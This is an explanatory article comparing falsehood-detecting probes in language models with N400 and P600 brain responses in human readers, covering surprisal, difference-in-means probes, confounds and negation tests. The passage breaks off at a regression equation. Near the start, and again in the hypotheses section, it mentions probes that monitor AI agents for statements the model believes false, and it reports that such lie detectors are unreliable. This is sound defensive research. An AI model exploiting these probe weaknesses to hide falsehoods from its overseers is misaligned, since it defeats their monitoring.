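# Do falsehood signals in language models differ from mere surprise?

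## Surprisal, truth probes and brain potentials

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it computes many intermediate numbers as it processes a sentence. A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to tell true statements from false ones. They hope that some pattern in the numbers, a falsehood signal, marks a statement as false.

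Interest in such signals is partly practical. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and used them to monitor AI agents that work with software tools. A probe reuses numbers the model already computes, so running it takes far less computation than having a second language model read every step.

"The city of Paris is in Japan" is false, and it is also an improbable string of words. A detector that separates it from "The city of Paris is in France" may be responding to either property, and success on a thousand similar pairs would not show which. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements built on this template in *The Geometry of Truth*, and the correlation between the statements' truth and the log probability a model assigned them was 0.85. Psychologists faced a similar problem much earlier, when they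 recorded the brain's electrical response to words that were false, odd or merely unexpected.

### Surprisal and perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, write it for the word wᵢ as

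S(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where the bar means "given the preceding words". Suppose that after "The city of Paris is in" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.8 and "Japan" a probability of 0.001. With natural logarithms, the surprisal of "France" is 0.22 and that of "Japan" is 6.9. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3.

These probabilities come from text, and only indirectly from facts. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) illustrates surprisal with "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" is more likely than "Tokyo". The paper adds that the model may have learned only that "Paris" appears more often at the end of such sentences. The false ending is more surprising here because people mostly write true things about capitals. A false ending can be less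 surprising than a true one where people often repeat a mistake, or where an earlier "not" makes the expected word wrong.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through "I want English food" with a model that looks back only one word. They multiply 0.25 for "I" at the start of a sentence, 0.33 for "want", 0.0011 for "English", 0.5 for "food" and 0.68 for the end of the sentence, which gives 0.000031. Taking negative natural logarithms turns this product into a sum of surprisals, 1.4 + 1.1 + 6.8 + 0.7 + 0.4, or about 10.4, and "English" contributes roughly two thirds of it.

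A longer text nearly always has a lower probability than a shorter one, which makes raw probabilities hard to compare. Perplexity removes most of the effect of length. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp[(S(w₁) + … + S(w_N)) / N]

For the restaurant sentence, the average is about 2.1 and the perplexity about 8, the same as if there were eight equally likely words at every step. Jurafsky and Martin also give a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, the perplexity of any text is 3. If "red" has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the sequence "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

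Both measures depend on the model as well as the text. On the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that looks back one word and 109 for one that looks back two. A researcher who wants to rule out surprise as the explanation for a probe's behaviour should therefore ideally measure surprise with the model under study. The choice of measure also matters, because in a long statement with one wrong word, the surprisal of that word can be very high while the perplexity of the whole statement stays ordinary, and a probe's output might track one and not the other.

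### Reading truth from activations

At each of its layers, a modern language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe takes one or more of these lists as input. Marks and Tegmark used the activations at the full stop after a statement, where the model has processed the whole statement. A full stop is about as expected after "Japan" as after "France", so if a probe at that position responds to surprise, the model must have carried information about it forward from the earlier word.

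The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, so that the weights pick out a direction in the activation space. If moving along that direction takes one from false statements to true ones, researchers speak of a truth direction. One way to find it is to subtract averages. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation over the true training statements and μ⁻ the mean over the false ones. The difference-in-means probe uses

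θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θ·x)

where x is the activation of a new statement and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In a simple example with two activations per statement, two true statements lie at (5, 1) and (3, 1), and two false ones at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The class means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so θ is (3, 0). The second activation gets no weight because its average is the same in both classes. Marks and Tegmark first centre the data, which here means subtracting the overall mean of (2.5, 1). A new statement at (4, 3) then becomes (1.5, 2). Its weighted sum is 4.5 and p is 0.99, so the probe classes it as true.

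Logistic regression, the other common method, produces the same kind of formula but finds the weights by adjusting them until the probe gives the correct training labels as high a probability as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the standard linear probe as a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another feature partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from that direction to cancel the interference. This may well improve classification, but it makes the weights a worse estimate of the truth direction.

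Neither method has anything to go on except the labels, and this is where surprisal gets in. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activation of a statement is

x = t·u + s·v + other features

where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, s is the statement's surprisal, and u and v are the directions along which the model represents each. If the other features balance out between the classes, the difference in means is

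θ = u + (average s of true statements − average s of false statements)·v

Unless the two averages are equal, the probe picks up a share of v that depends on the training set. Even if the model had no representation of truth, so that u was zero, the probe would still separate the training statements, provided that true and false ones differed enough in surprisal.

This is a special case of an old worry about probes, that a model need not use everything a probe can extract. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, therefore advises researchers to build in controls. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that early studies tested whether a probe could extract properties as different as syntactic category and sentence length from a layer's activations, and they urge care in interpreting positive results.

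Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, if a falsehood detector scores three false statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three true ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the detector ranks the cases backwards. One would expect this from a detector of surprise on a test set where the false statements are the expected ones. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, so it cannot be used to predict how many false alarms will occur in practice.

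### Brain potentials and the N400

Scalp electrodes record the summed electrical activity of large groups of neurons. The response to any single word is too small to see in the raw recording. *Time is of the Essence* (Beres, 2017) explains that researchers therefore take the stretch of recording after each stimulus, align the stretches by when the stimulus appeared and average them. Activity unrelated to the stimulus largely cancels, leaving the event-related potential, or ERP. If the response is 5 microvolts and the background fluctuates by about 20, averaging 40 trials keeps the response at 5 and reduces the background to about 3, because averaging divides random noise by the square root of the number of trials. Names for the peaks usually combine a letter for the polarity with a typical time in milliseconds.

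Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, discovered the N400. Each subject silently read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. In two of the experiments, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that was grammatical but did not fit the meaning, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks." These endings produced the N400, a negative wave that began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 400. The wave was larger for strong misfits ("He took a sip from the transmitter") than for moderate ones ("He took a sip from the waterfall").

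In a third experiment all the sentences made sense, but a quarter of them ended in a word printed in larger letters. These words were also unexpected, yet they produced a series of late positive peaks and no N400. This was evidence, as early as 1980, that the brain does not respond to every kind of surprise in the same way. However, the experiments did not test truth. Participants did not have to judge whether a man really took a sip from a waterfall, which is possible.

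Later work changed researchers' view of what the N400 measures. Michaelov and Bergen describe evidence that it shrinks when the context supports a word, but does not grow because a word violates a prediction. On this account, "socks" gets something like the full response and "butter" a reduced one. Surprisal is similar in that it depends only on how probable the actual word was, not on how the remaining probability was spread over other words.

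Before language models were good enough, psychologists estimated that probability by asking people. The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who supply it when they fill a gap in a sentence. If 70 out of 100 people complete "He spread the warm bread with" by writing "butter", the cloze probability of "butter" is 0.7. The measure barely distinguishes between very unlikely words. Presumably almost nobody would offer "waterfall" or "transmitter" as something to sip from, so both would score near zero, but the two kinds of ending produced N400s of different size. A language model can give two such words different probabilities.

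The P600 is a positive wave from roughly 500 to 800 milliseconds after a word. Researchers first linked it to ungrammatical or unexpected sentence structure, and later found it for some semantic anomalies.

All ERP evidence calls for some caution. Mankowitz (2023) notes in *Category Mistakes Electrified* that the technique detects only large populations of neurons that are active together and suitably arranged, so the brain may distinguish two kinds of sentence without producing a difference in the scalp recording. Researchers usually take a difference in polarity or scalp distribution as a sign of different processes, and a difference in size as a sign of more or less of the same process. Both assumptions are reasonable, but recordings alone cannot confirm them.

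### Five properties that often occur together

"The city of Paris is in Japan" is false and improbable. Other sentences in these experiments are implausible (they describe something that does not usually happen), semantically anomalous (their words do not combine into ordinary sense), or ungrammatical. The examples below isolate each property about as well as English allows.

| Property | Example | What it leaves out |
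|---|---|---|
| False | The city of Paris is not in France. | It is grammatical and meaningful, and "France" is an expected ending. |
| Improbable | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | It is true ("nariz" means "nose") and nothing about it is implausible. |
| Implausible | Tsutomu Yamaguchi survived the atomic bombings of both Hiroshima and Nagasaki. | It is true, and a model that has met the name in its training text can predict much of it. |
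| Semantically anomalous | Colorless green ideas sleep furiously. | It is grammatical, and linguists quote it so often that the later words are easy to predict. |
| Ungrammatical | All turtles have four leg. | Its content is true and plausible. |

The first two examples draw on Marks and Tegmark, who report that LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Beres gives the turtle sentence as an example of a grammatical error that does not produce an N400. The sentence is still somewhat improbable, since "leg" is less expected there than "legs". More generally, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that the models in the study give grammatical sentences a higher probability, on average, than their ungrammatical counterparts.

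Anomaly is the hardest property to isolate. Some philosophers Mankowitz reviews hold that a sentence such as "The red number is divisible by three" has no truth value, while others hold that it is meaningful and only breaks a presupposition. Anomaly is also hard to distinguish from implausibility. *Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* uses "The cat will bake the food" as an example of a semantically inappropriate word, though a child would easily understand the sentence in a picture book.

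### Three hypotheses about what a probe reads

The first hypothesis is that a truth probe measures only surprise. In the notation above, its direction θ contains v but not u. If so, its scores should follow surprisal on all text, and it should do worse than chance on text where false statements are more probable than true ones.

The second hypothesis is that the model encodes truth separately from surprisal and the probe tracks that encoding. If so, the probe should still distinguish true statements from false ones when their surprisal is equal, and it should classify "nariz does not mean giraffe" as true even though it is an odd thing to write.

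The third is that the probe's scores reflect both truth and surprisal. They should then change with either one when the other is held constant, and the probe's accuracy should depend on how the two are combined in a particular test. A probe trained on unbalanced data can pick up both even if the model encodes truth separately, so a probe's failure does not show that the model lacks a truth signal. Unbalanced data can also make a probe pick up other properties. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which truth and a potential confound point in opposite directions, and concluded that current lie-detection probes are far from reliable.

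To the extent that a probe used to catch false statements responds to surprise rather than falsehood, it will flag surprising true statements and miss unsurprising false ones.

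## False sentences and the N400 in human readers

Dutch trains are yellow, and most Dutch people know it. Hagoort, Hald and colleagues (2004) used such facts to compare false sentences with meaningless ones. Thirty people read sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", one word at a time, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In the false version the trains were white, and in the meaningless version they were sour. There were 40 sentences of each kind. Trains can be white, so readers need to know about Dutch trains to notice that the second version is false. Knowing that "sour" describes tastes is enough to notice that the third is odd.

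Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". Both effects began about 300 milliseconds after the word appeared, and their distributions over the scalp did not differ significantly (P = 0.9). If readers first worked out what a sentence means and only then checked it against what they know, as one theory proposes, the response to "white" should have begun later than the response to "sour".

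Compared with true words, F(1,29) was 27.4 for false words and 73.0 for anomalous ones. When two conditions are compared, the square root of F is the average difference divided by its standard error, so the false words differed from the true ones by about 5.2 standard errors and the anomalous words by about 8.5. The N400 effect was slightly larger for anomaly than for falsehood (P < 0.05). When people read the same sentences in a brain scanner, false and anomalous words both raised activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex.

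False and anomalous sentences produced different responses when Hagoort and colleagues broke the recordings down by frequency, although the N400 alone looks like one response that varies in strength with how badly a word fits. Activity in the gamma band (35 to 45 cycles per second) increased between 400 and 600 milliseconds after false words, but not after true or anomalous ones. Activity in the theta band (4 to 7 cycles per second) increased after all three, most strongly after anomalous words. The researchers suggested that the brain keeps a record of what made a sentence hard to interpret.

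The gamma increase did not appear for "sour", which fits its sentence even worse than "white" does. A pure surprise signal should have appeared for both words. The evidence is thin, though. Only eight of 29 single-electrode t-tests reached P < 0.05, and neighbouring electrodes record much the same activity. The researchers also appear to have chosen the frequency band and time window after looking at the data. The theta difference between anomalous words and the rest barely reached significance (F = 4.2, with a threshold of 4.18), although a separate test at a frontal electrode was clearer (F = 11.2). *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) cites two replications of the N400 effect and none of the gamma increase.

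### Was "white" simply less expected?

Dutch readers presumably expected "yellow" more than "white", so the N400 result has the same confound as a truth probe trained on cities and countries. Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014) report in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds* that the true words in the 2004 experiment had an average cloze probability of 49%, and that some reached 100%. After "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited", almost everyone expects "Germany", so any other word would be surprising whether or not it made the sentence false.

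Martin and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with less predictable sentences and 18 English readers. One sentence began "In a jewellery store one can buy", which can continue in many ways. The next word was "bracelets" in the true version, "croissants" in the false one and "brains" in the anomalous one. The true words had an average cloze probability of 8.9% and were on average the third most popular completion. False words still produced a larger N400 than true ones, and anomalous words produced the largest.

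This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Surprisal is logarithmic, so the gap in surprisal between two words depends on the ratio of their probabilities. If a false word has a probability of 0.001, a true word with a probability of 0.49 is less surprising by 6.2 nats, and one with a probability of 0.089 is less surprising by 4.5 nats. Making the true word much less predictable therefore removes only about a quarter of the gap. The real gap is unknown because the false words had a cloze probability of zero.

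After the recording, participants marked each sentence as true, false or unknown to them, and the researchers sorted the trials by these answers. Participants called 73% of the false sentences false. The larger N400 therefore occurred for sentences that the reader considered false. For sentences that readers could not judge, slightly more than half of which were false, the N400 did not differ significantly from the N400 to true sentences. But it did not differ significantly from the N400 to anomalous sentences either, and there were only about 11 unjudged sentences per reader, so this comparison shows little.

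The 200 milliseconds in the paper's title are the delay between two effects, not the time the brain takes to detect falsehood. Brain responses to anomalous words began to differ from responses to true ones about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, while responses to false words began to differ only after about 350. Martin and colleagues conclude that readers access literal meaning before they check facts, contrary to the 2004 paper, which did not report on such early responses. They may be right, but the anomalous words were also less related to their sentences than the false ones were (in one set, the true, false and anomalous words for what women wear in summer are "sandals", "boots" and "carrots"). This could have produced a larger effect, and larger effects usually become statistically detectable sooner. Either way, the experiment found no response to falsehood before the usual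 time of the N400.

### Negation reverses truth and leaves the words alone

Adding the word "not" is a better way to separate a sentence's truth from how well its words fit together. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people simple statements about categories and asked them to press a button for true or false. Adding "not" to the false sentence "A sparrow is a vehicle" makes it true, though "sparrow" and "vehicle" are still an odd pair.

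| Sentence | Truth | Do the nouns match? | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird. | True | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle. | False | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird. | False | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle. | True | No | Larger |

The size of the N400 depended on whether the two nouns matched, not on whether the sentence was true, even though participants had to judge its truth. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the response reflects a mismatch between the nouns at an early stage of comprehension, and that readers process "not" only after they have understood the statement it denies.

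*Negation and the N400* (Dudschig, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readers had simply had too little time. It used German sentences with the same critical adjective, such as "Zebras are stripy" (true), "Ladybirds are stripy" (false) and "Thoughts are stripy" (nonsense). Adding "not" makes the first false and the second true, while the third remains at least odd. In the first experiment, "not" came just before the adjective. In the second, it came at the start ("It is not true that ladybirds are stripy"), which gave readers several words' worth of time to prepare for the adjective.

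The extra time made no difference. Averaged over affirmative and negated sentences, the N400 in the first experiment was −1.21 microvolts for the zebra sentences, −2.54 for the ladybird sentences and −2.98 for the nonsense. In the second it was −0.86, −2.41 and −3.32. Negation did not significantly change the pattern in either experiment. Because an experiment can miss an effect if it is too small, the researchers also compared models of the data. The combined data from both experiments were about 143 times more probable under a model that included only sentence type than under one that also included negation and its interaction with sentence type.

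"Zebras are not stripy" is false, but it produced a small N400, as a true sentence would. Dudschig and colleagues also looked for an effect of negation throughout the first second after the adjective and found none. However, their readers did not have to judge whether the sentences were true. The researchers point out that readers may have fully understood the negation without the N400 reflecting it.

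Haase and colleagues tested false words that were closely related to the true ones, whereas a robin and a truck, or a ladybird and stripes, are far apart in meaning. George Clooney is an actor, so they used "George Clooney is currently a singer" as the false sentence and "George Clooney is not a singer" as the true negated one. They wrote similar sentences about other celebrities. In 31 German readers, false affirmative sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones, by 0.69 microvolts, over the right rear of the head, where N400 effects are typically strong. For negated sentences the difference was reversed, with true ones producing a larger N400 than false ones by 0.39 microvolts, but this difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.17).

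The reversal was therefore weaker than with sparrows and vehicles. Haase and colleagues suggest that readers partly took the negation into account. It is also possible that "actor" and "singer" are so alike that readers had less of a mismatch to detect.

### When the N400 does follow truth

People mostly use "not" to deny something a listener might have believed, so they rarely say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that earlier results came from the strangeness of such sentences, so they compared natural and unnatural negation.

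The natural set contained sentences such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". The unnatural set contained sentences such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", which is true but pointless. Thirty students had rated both kinds beforehand on a scale from 1 to 5. True negated sentences scored 4.52 for truth and 3.90 for naturalness in the natural set, and 4.77 and 1.93 in the unnatural set. Each sentence also had an affirmative version and a version with the opposite adjective ("safe"). "Dangerous" therefore made some sentences true and others false, so the adjective itself cannot explain a difference between true and false sentences.

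Among the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones (F(1,23) = 16.46), and "not" made no difference to this effect (F = 0.012). Negation evidently does not prevent readers from immediately relating a word to what they know. Among the unnatural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 only in affirmative sentences. In "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", for example, the N400 to "dangerous" was about as large as the N400 to "safe" in the false version.

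But the N400 results fit naturalness better than truth, so they don't show that natural negation turns the N400 into a truth signal. Raters had instructions to call every false sentence unnatural, and all the true sentences in the scuba-diving set scored close to 4 for naturalness, so truth and naturalness coincided in that set. The two differed only in true sentences like the one about bulletproof vests, where the N400 followed naturalness. Sorting all eight conditions by naturalness correctly separates those with small N400s from those with large ones, while sorting by truth misplaces one. Nieuwland and Kuperberg interpret the response as depending on pragmatic as well as factual knowledge, possibly because both shape what readers expect next.

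Later work suggests that expectation is even more important. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, describe a follow-up study in which Nieuwland controlled the cloze probability of the critical words. Truth had the same effect on the N400 with and without negation when the words were predictable, but the earlier pattern reappeared when they were not.

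*To predict or not to predict* (Spychalska, Haase and Werning, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration, with five experiments in which people compared sentences with pictures. False sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones when the context left only one likely continuation, but true sentences produced the larger N400 when it left several. Both results held with and without negation, so even a true affirmative sentence can produce a larger N400 than a false one.

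The question is not fully settled. Farshchi (2026), in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, agrees that predictability is what allows falsehood to affect the N400. But *Informative Use of Negation* tested people learning the meanings of invented words, a task in which it helps to be told what a word does not mean, and found the N400 insensitive to "not". If that result holds, an informative negation may not be enough to make the N400 sensitive to falsehood. The response times in Rück and colleagues' experiment also complicate the explanation. They used coloured shapes, which have no long-standing associations with particular colours, and still found that truth sped up responses to affirmative sentences but not to negative ones, and that greater predictability did not change this.

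Rück and colleagues also warn of a circularity in this literature. Some researchers assume that readers apply negation at once and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect it and test whether readers apply negation at once. A null result would suggest that the N400 doesn't reflect negation under the first assumption, but that readers don't apply negation at once under the second.

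### Later responses in people who are judging truth

If the N400 comes too early or depends too much on expectation to reflect falsehood, a later response might. Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013) looked for one in *Validating the truth of propositions*. Two groups read true and false sentences, half of them negated. On some trials, both groups had to press the matching button when the word "true" or "false" appeared. On the other trials, one group judged whether the sentence was true, and the other judged only whether a second sentence was identical to the first.

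Mismatched words produced a larger N400 in both groups. False sentences also produced a more negative signal between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, but only in the group that judged truth. People in that group also pressed the "true" button faster after a true sentence and the "false" button faster after a false one. According to Haase and colleagues, the late negativity appeared at 500 to 800 milliseconds for affirmative sentences and only at 800 to 1,000 milliseconds for negative ones.

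The negative sentences matter most because they help separate the late negativity from the N400. After "A robin is a truck", a late negativity could be the tail of a large N400. After a false negative sentence such as "A robin is not a bird", the N400 is small, so a late negativity needs a different explanation. The delay of up to 300 milliseconds also makes sense if readers must take an extra step to apply the "not". The late response is therefore a much better candidate for a falsehood signal than the N400. It could still reflect the decision to answer "false" more than the falsehood itself, since it appeared only in people who had to make that decision. Haase and colleagues note that its absence in the other group is a null result, so a weaker response there may have gone undetected.

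Herbert and Kübler (2011), in *Dogs Cannot Bark*, found something similar in 18 listeners who silently judged spoken sentences. Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word, false statements such as "dogs cannot bark" produced a larger negativity at the front of the head and a larger positivity further back than true ones such as "dogs cannot speak". Listeners had a 1.5-second pause after the negation, so they were not rushed. However, because every sentence was negated, all the false ones joined related words and all the true ones joined unrelated words. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of word relatedness.

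All these studies average the signal over trials and compare its height at chosen electrodes, which may miss information spread across the scalp. *Multivariate pattern analysis of EEG reveals nuanced impact of negation* applied pattern analysis to recordings from people judging sentences about robins, and reports effects of negation in the N400 window and later. Pattern analysis is more like a truth probe than averaging is, and it needs the same controls.

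### Negation as a test for any falsehood detector

The N400 can show that knowledge of the world affects how a reader processes a word within about 400 milliseconds. Readers need to know about Dutch trains to find "white" wrong, because nothing in the word's dictionary meaning makes it a bad description of a train. However, you can't tell from the size of an N400 whether a sentence is false. A falsehood detector based on the N400 would seem to work well if it were tested only on sentences like the ones about Dutch trains, but it would miss the false sentence "Zebras are not stripy" and flag the true sentence "Ladybirds are not stripy".

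The four-way design catches this error, and it works for any detector that gives a sentence a falsehood score. Let A stand for the average score of affirmative sentences and N for that of negated ones. Then

truth effect = ½ [(A_false − A_true) + (N_false − N_true)]

mismatch effect = ½ [(A_false − A_true) − (N_false − N_true)]

The truth effect is the average amount by which falsehood raises the score, and the mismatch effect is the average amount by which mismatched words raise it. Haase and colleagues found that the N400 was 0.69 microvolts larger for false than for true affirmative sentences, and 0.39 microvolts smaller for false than for true negated ones. This gives a truth effect of 0.15 microvolts and a mismatch effect of 0.54 microvolts. They found no significant overall effect of truth.

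A detector that detects only mismatch would have an AUROC above 0.5 on affirmative sentences and below 0.5 by the same amount on negated ones. If a researcher pooled the two, these differences would cancel and the detector would look useless, even though it was reliably tracking mismatch instead of falsehood. Reporting the two results separately is therefore worthwhile, including for language models, which researchers have also tested on negated statements.

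Passing the test does not rule out surprise as the explanation. After "A sparrow is not a", the false ending "bird" is probably more expected than the true ending "vehicle", which separates falsehood from surprise. But after "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very", the true ending "dangerous" is probably the expected one, so a detector of surprise could appear to understand negation. Researchers using this design should measure the surprisal of every critical word and include plenty of negated sentences whose true version is the more surprising one. The results of Wiswede and colleagues also suggest running the same sentences with and without a question about their truth, because a falsehood signal may appear only when the task requires judging truth.

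## The P600 and models that predict brain responses from surprisal

Most readers would expect James to unlock a door, so the last word is unexpected in both "James unlocked the laptop" and "James unlocked the gardener", but only the second sentence describes something impossible. Both words produce a larger N400 than "door", and the two N400s are about the same size. When the sentence ends a short story, however, the brain's responses to the two words differ in the half second after the N400.

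### The P600 after errors of grammar and of meaning

Osterhout and Holcomb described the P600 in 1992, using sentences such as "The broker persuaded to sell the stock". At the word "to", readers must either reinterpret "persuaded" as "who was persuaded" or conclude that the sentence is ungrammatical. The finding suggested a simple division in which the N400 marks problems of meaning and the P600 marks problems of grammar.

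A 1998 experiment by Ainsworth-Darnell and colleagues fits this division fairly well. Participants read "The chef entrusted the recipe to relatives before he left Italy", a version with "carrots" in place of "relatives", and a version without "to". *Decomposition of surprisal* (Li and Futrell, 2024) reports that "carrots" produced an N400, the missing "to" produced a P600, and a sentence with both errors produced both responses. But Michaelov and Bergen report that the missing "to" also raised the N400 somewhat, and that the original paper found no significant N400 difference between the two kinds of error.

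The division broke down when grammatical sentences also produced a P600. In 2005 Kim and Osterhout compared sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring" and "The dusty tabletop was devouring". Neither meals nor tabletops devour anything. The tabletop sentence produced an N400, as expected for a semantic anomaly, but the meal sentence produced a P600. People do devour meals, and changing the verb to "devoured" makes the sentence ordinary, so readers seem to have treated an error of meaning as a grammatical one. In *Going the Extra Mile*, Brothers, Wlotko and colleagues (2020) cite a similar result for "Every morning for breakfast the eggs would eat".

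Researchers have explained this "semantic" P600 as a conflict between two interpretations, as a second look at the sentence, or as a prolonged attempt to make sense of it. Eye movements give some support to the second explanation. Copeland and Payne (2025), in *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context*, describe an experiment by Metzner and colleagues. The late positivity appeared on trials where readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. On trials without such jumps, readers showed a long negative wave instead and understood the sentences less well.

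### Separate responses to unexpected and anomalous words

The P600 is strongest over the back of the head. A different positive wave, over the front, follows words that are plausible but break a strong expectation. Brothers and colleagues measured both waves in three experiments that varied how much readers knew before the critical word appeared.

The first experiment used single sentences like the ones about James. The researchers chose 87 verbs that made one noun likely; on average, 63% of people completed the sentence with that noun. They paired each verb with the likely noun, an unexpected but plausible noun, and an anomalous noun. Fewer than 1% of people had supplied either of the last two. The same nouns were used as both unexpected and anomalous nouns ("gardener" is anomalous after "James unlocked the" but only unexpected after "Judy alerted the"), so the nouns cannot explain a difference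 between those two conditions.

The second experiment began each story with two vague sentences, such as ones about a man who thinks over his chores on the way home and then arrives. The third experiment used richer stories in which the whole situation made a noun likely. In one, Tim is baking a pie and flattens the "dough", the "foil" or the "onlookers". Thirty people read the single sentences, and another thirty read both kinds of story. The table gives the size of each response in microvolts, relative to the response to the expected word.

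| Context | N400 to unexpected words | Frontal positivity to unexpected words | P600 to anomalous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Two vague sentences first | 3.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Rich story first | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

In the rich stories, unexpected words raised the frontal positivity (t(29) = 5.33, where t is the average difference divided by its standard error), but anomalous words did not (t = 0.72). Anomalous words raised the P600 (t = 4.55), and unexpected words also made the signal at the back of the head more positive (t = 3.52). Brothers and colleagues plausibly attribute this last effect to the frontal wave spreading backwards, but it makes the two kinds of word harder to tell apart at the back than at the front.

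The frontal positivity did not simply grow with surprisal. Li and Futrell used the language model GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of these words. In the rich stories, the average was 3.8 for expected words, 8.7 for unexpected ones and 11.1 for anomalous ones. The frontal positivity was therefore small at the lowest surprisal, large in the middle and small again at the highest. The P600 is weaker evidence against a single scale, because the anomalous words also had the highest surprisal, even though they had been matched with the unexpected words on cloze probability.

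The single sentences produced neither late wave, although participants correctly judged 86% of the anomalous ones to make no sense. Readers can therefore notice an anomaly without producing a P600. Brothers and colleagues think that a story leads readers to build a mental model of the situation. In their view, the frontal positivity reflects readers revising that model to fit an unexpected word, and the P600 reflects their failing to fit the word in at all. Without a story, readers can do the task by checking whether the verb and noun go together.

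*Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* (Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood, 2018) had already reported a similar pattern in 32 German readers. The late signal at the back of the head averaged 0.98 microvolts for expected words, 1.38 for unexpected ones and 3.09 for anomalous ones. The study also tested whether it matters that an anomalous sentence could conceivably be true. For example, it is strange but possible for a woman with a small room to buy a pig to save space, whereas a man cannot be a "trick".

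Possible and impossible anomalies produced almost the same P600 (2.95 and 3.16 microvolts). At the front of the head, responses to the possible ones looked more like responses to merely unexpected words, but the difference from impossible ones was not significant (p = 0.068), and a further analysis found an effect of word length but none of possibility. The test was weak, however, because raters gave the "possible" anomalies an average of only 2.0 on a possibility scale from 1 to 4, and each reader saw at most 17 of them.

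These experiments showed words one at a time at a fixed pace, which is an unnatural way to read. Copeland and Payne instead recorded eye movements and brain activity from 43 people reading whole sentences, such as "When the power went out the house became dark like last time". In other versions, an unexpected word ("cold") or an anomalous one ("half") replaced "dark". Unexpected words produced a frontal signal 1.08 microvolts more positive than anomalous words did. Anomalous words produced a signal at the back of the head 0.58 microvolts more positive than unexpected words did, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499).

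Neither wave differed reliably from the response to expected words, so the experiment gives better evidence that responses to the two kinds of misfit differ from each other than that each kind produces its own response. The N400 began while readers were still looking at the preceding word, and its last part may have hidden some of the later response.

Reading times do not always increase with surprise either. In *Explaining away the impossible*, Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026) had 38 German speakers read sentences word by word at their own pace and judge whether each sentence was possible. One implausible sentence was "Every evening he wrote his thoughts in his bike". Readers spent about a quarter less time at the full stop after implausible words than after unexpected but plausible ones. They later recognised 56% of the implausible words and 75% of the unexpected ones.

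In an earlier experiment by Haeuser and Kray, people read implausible words more slowly and remembered them better, but they were reading for comprehension and did not judge plausibility. The judgement task may explain the reversal, because the unexpected sentences were hard to judge. Readers called only 58% of them possible, compared with 84% in a later untimed test with other people. Impossible sentences can be rejected quickly. If this explanation is right, the same misfit can slow a reader more or less depending on the task, while surprisal computed from the sentence alone does not change with the task.

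### Predicting the N400 from surprisal

To test surprisal as an explanation of the N400, researchers run the sentences from an experiment through a language model, record the surprisal of each critical word and fit an equation such as

N400ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁S(wⱼ) + uᵢ + vⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

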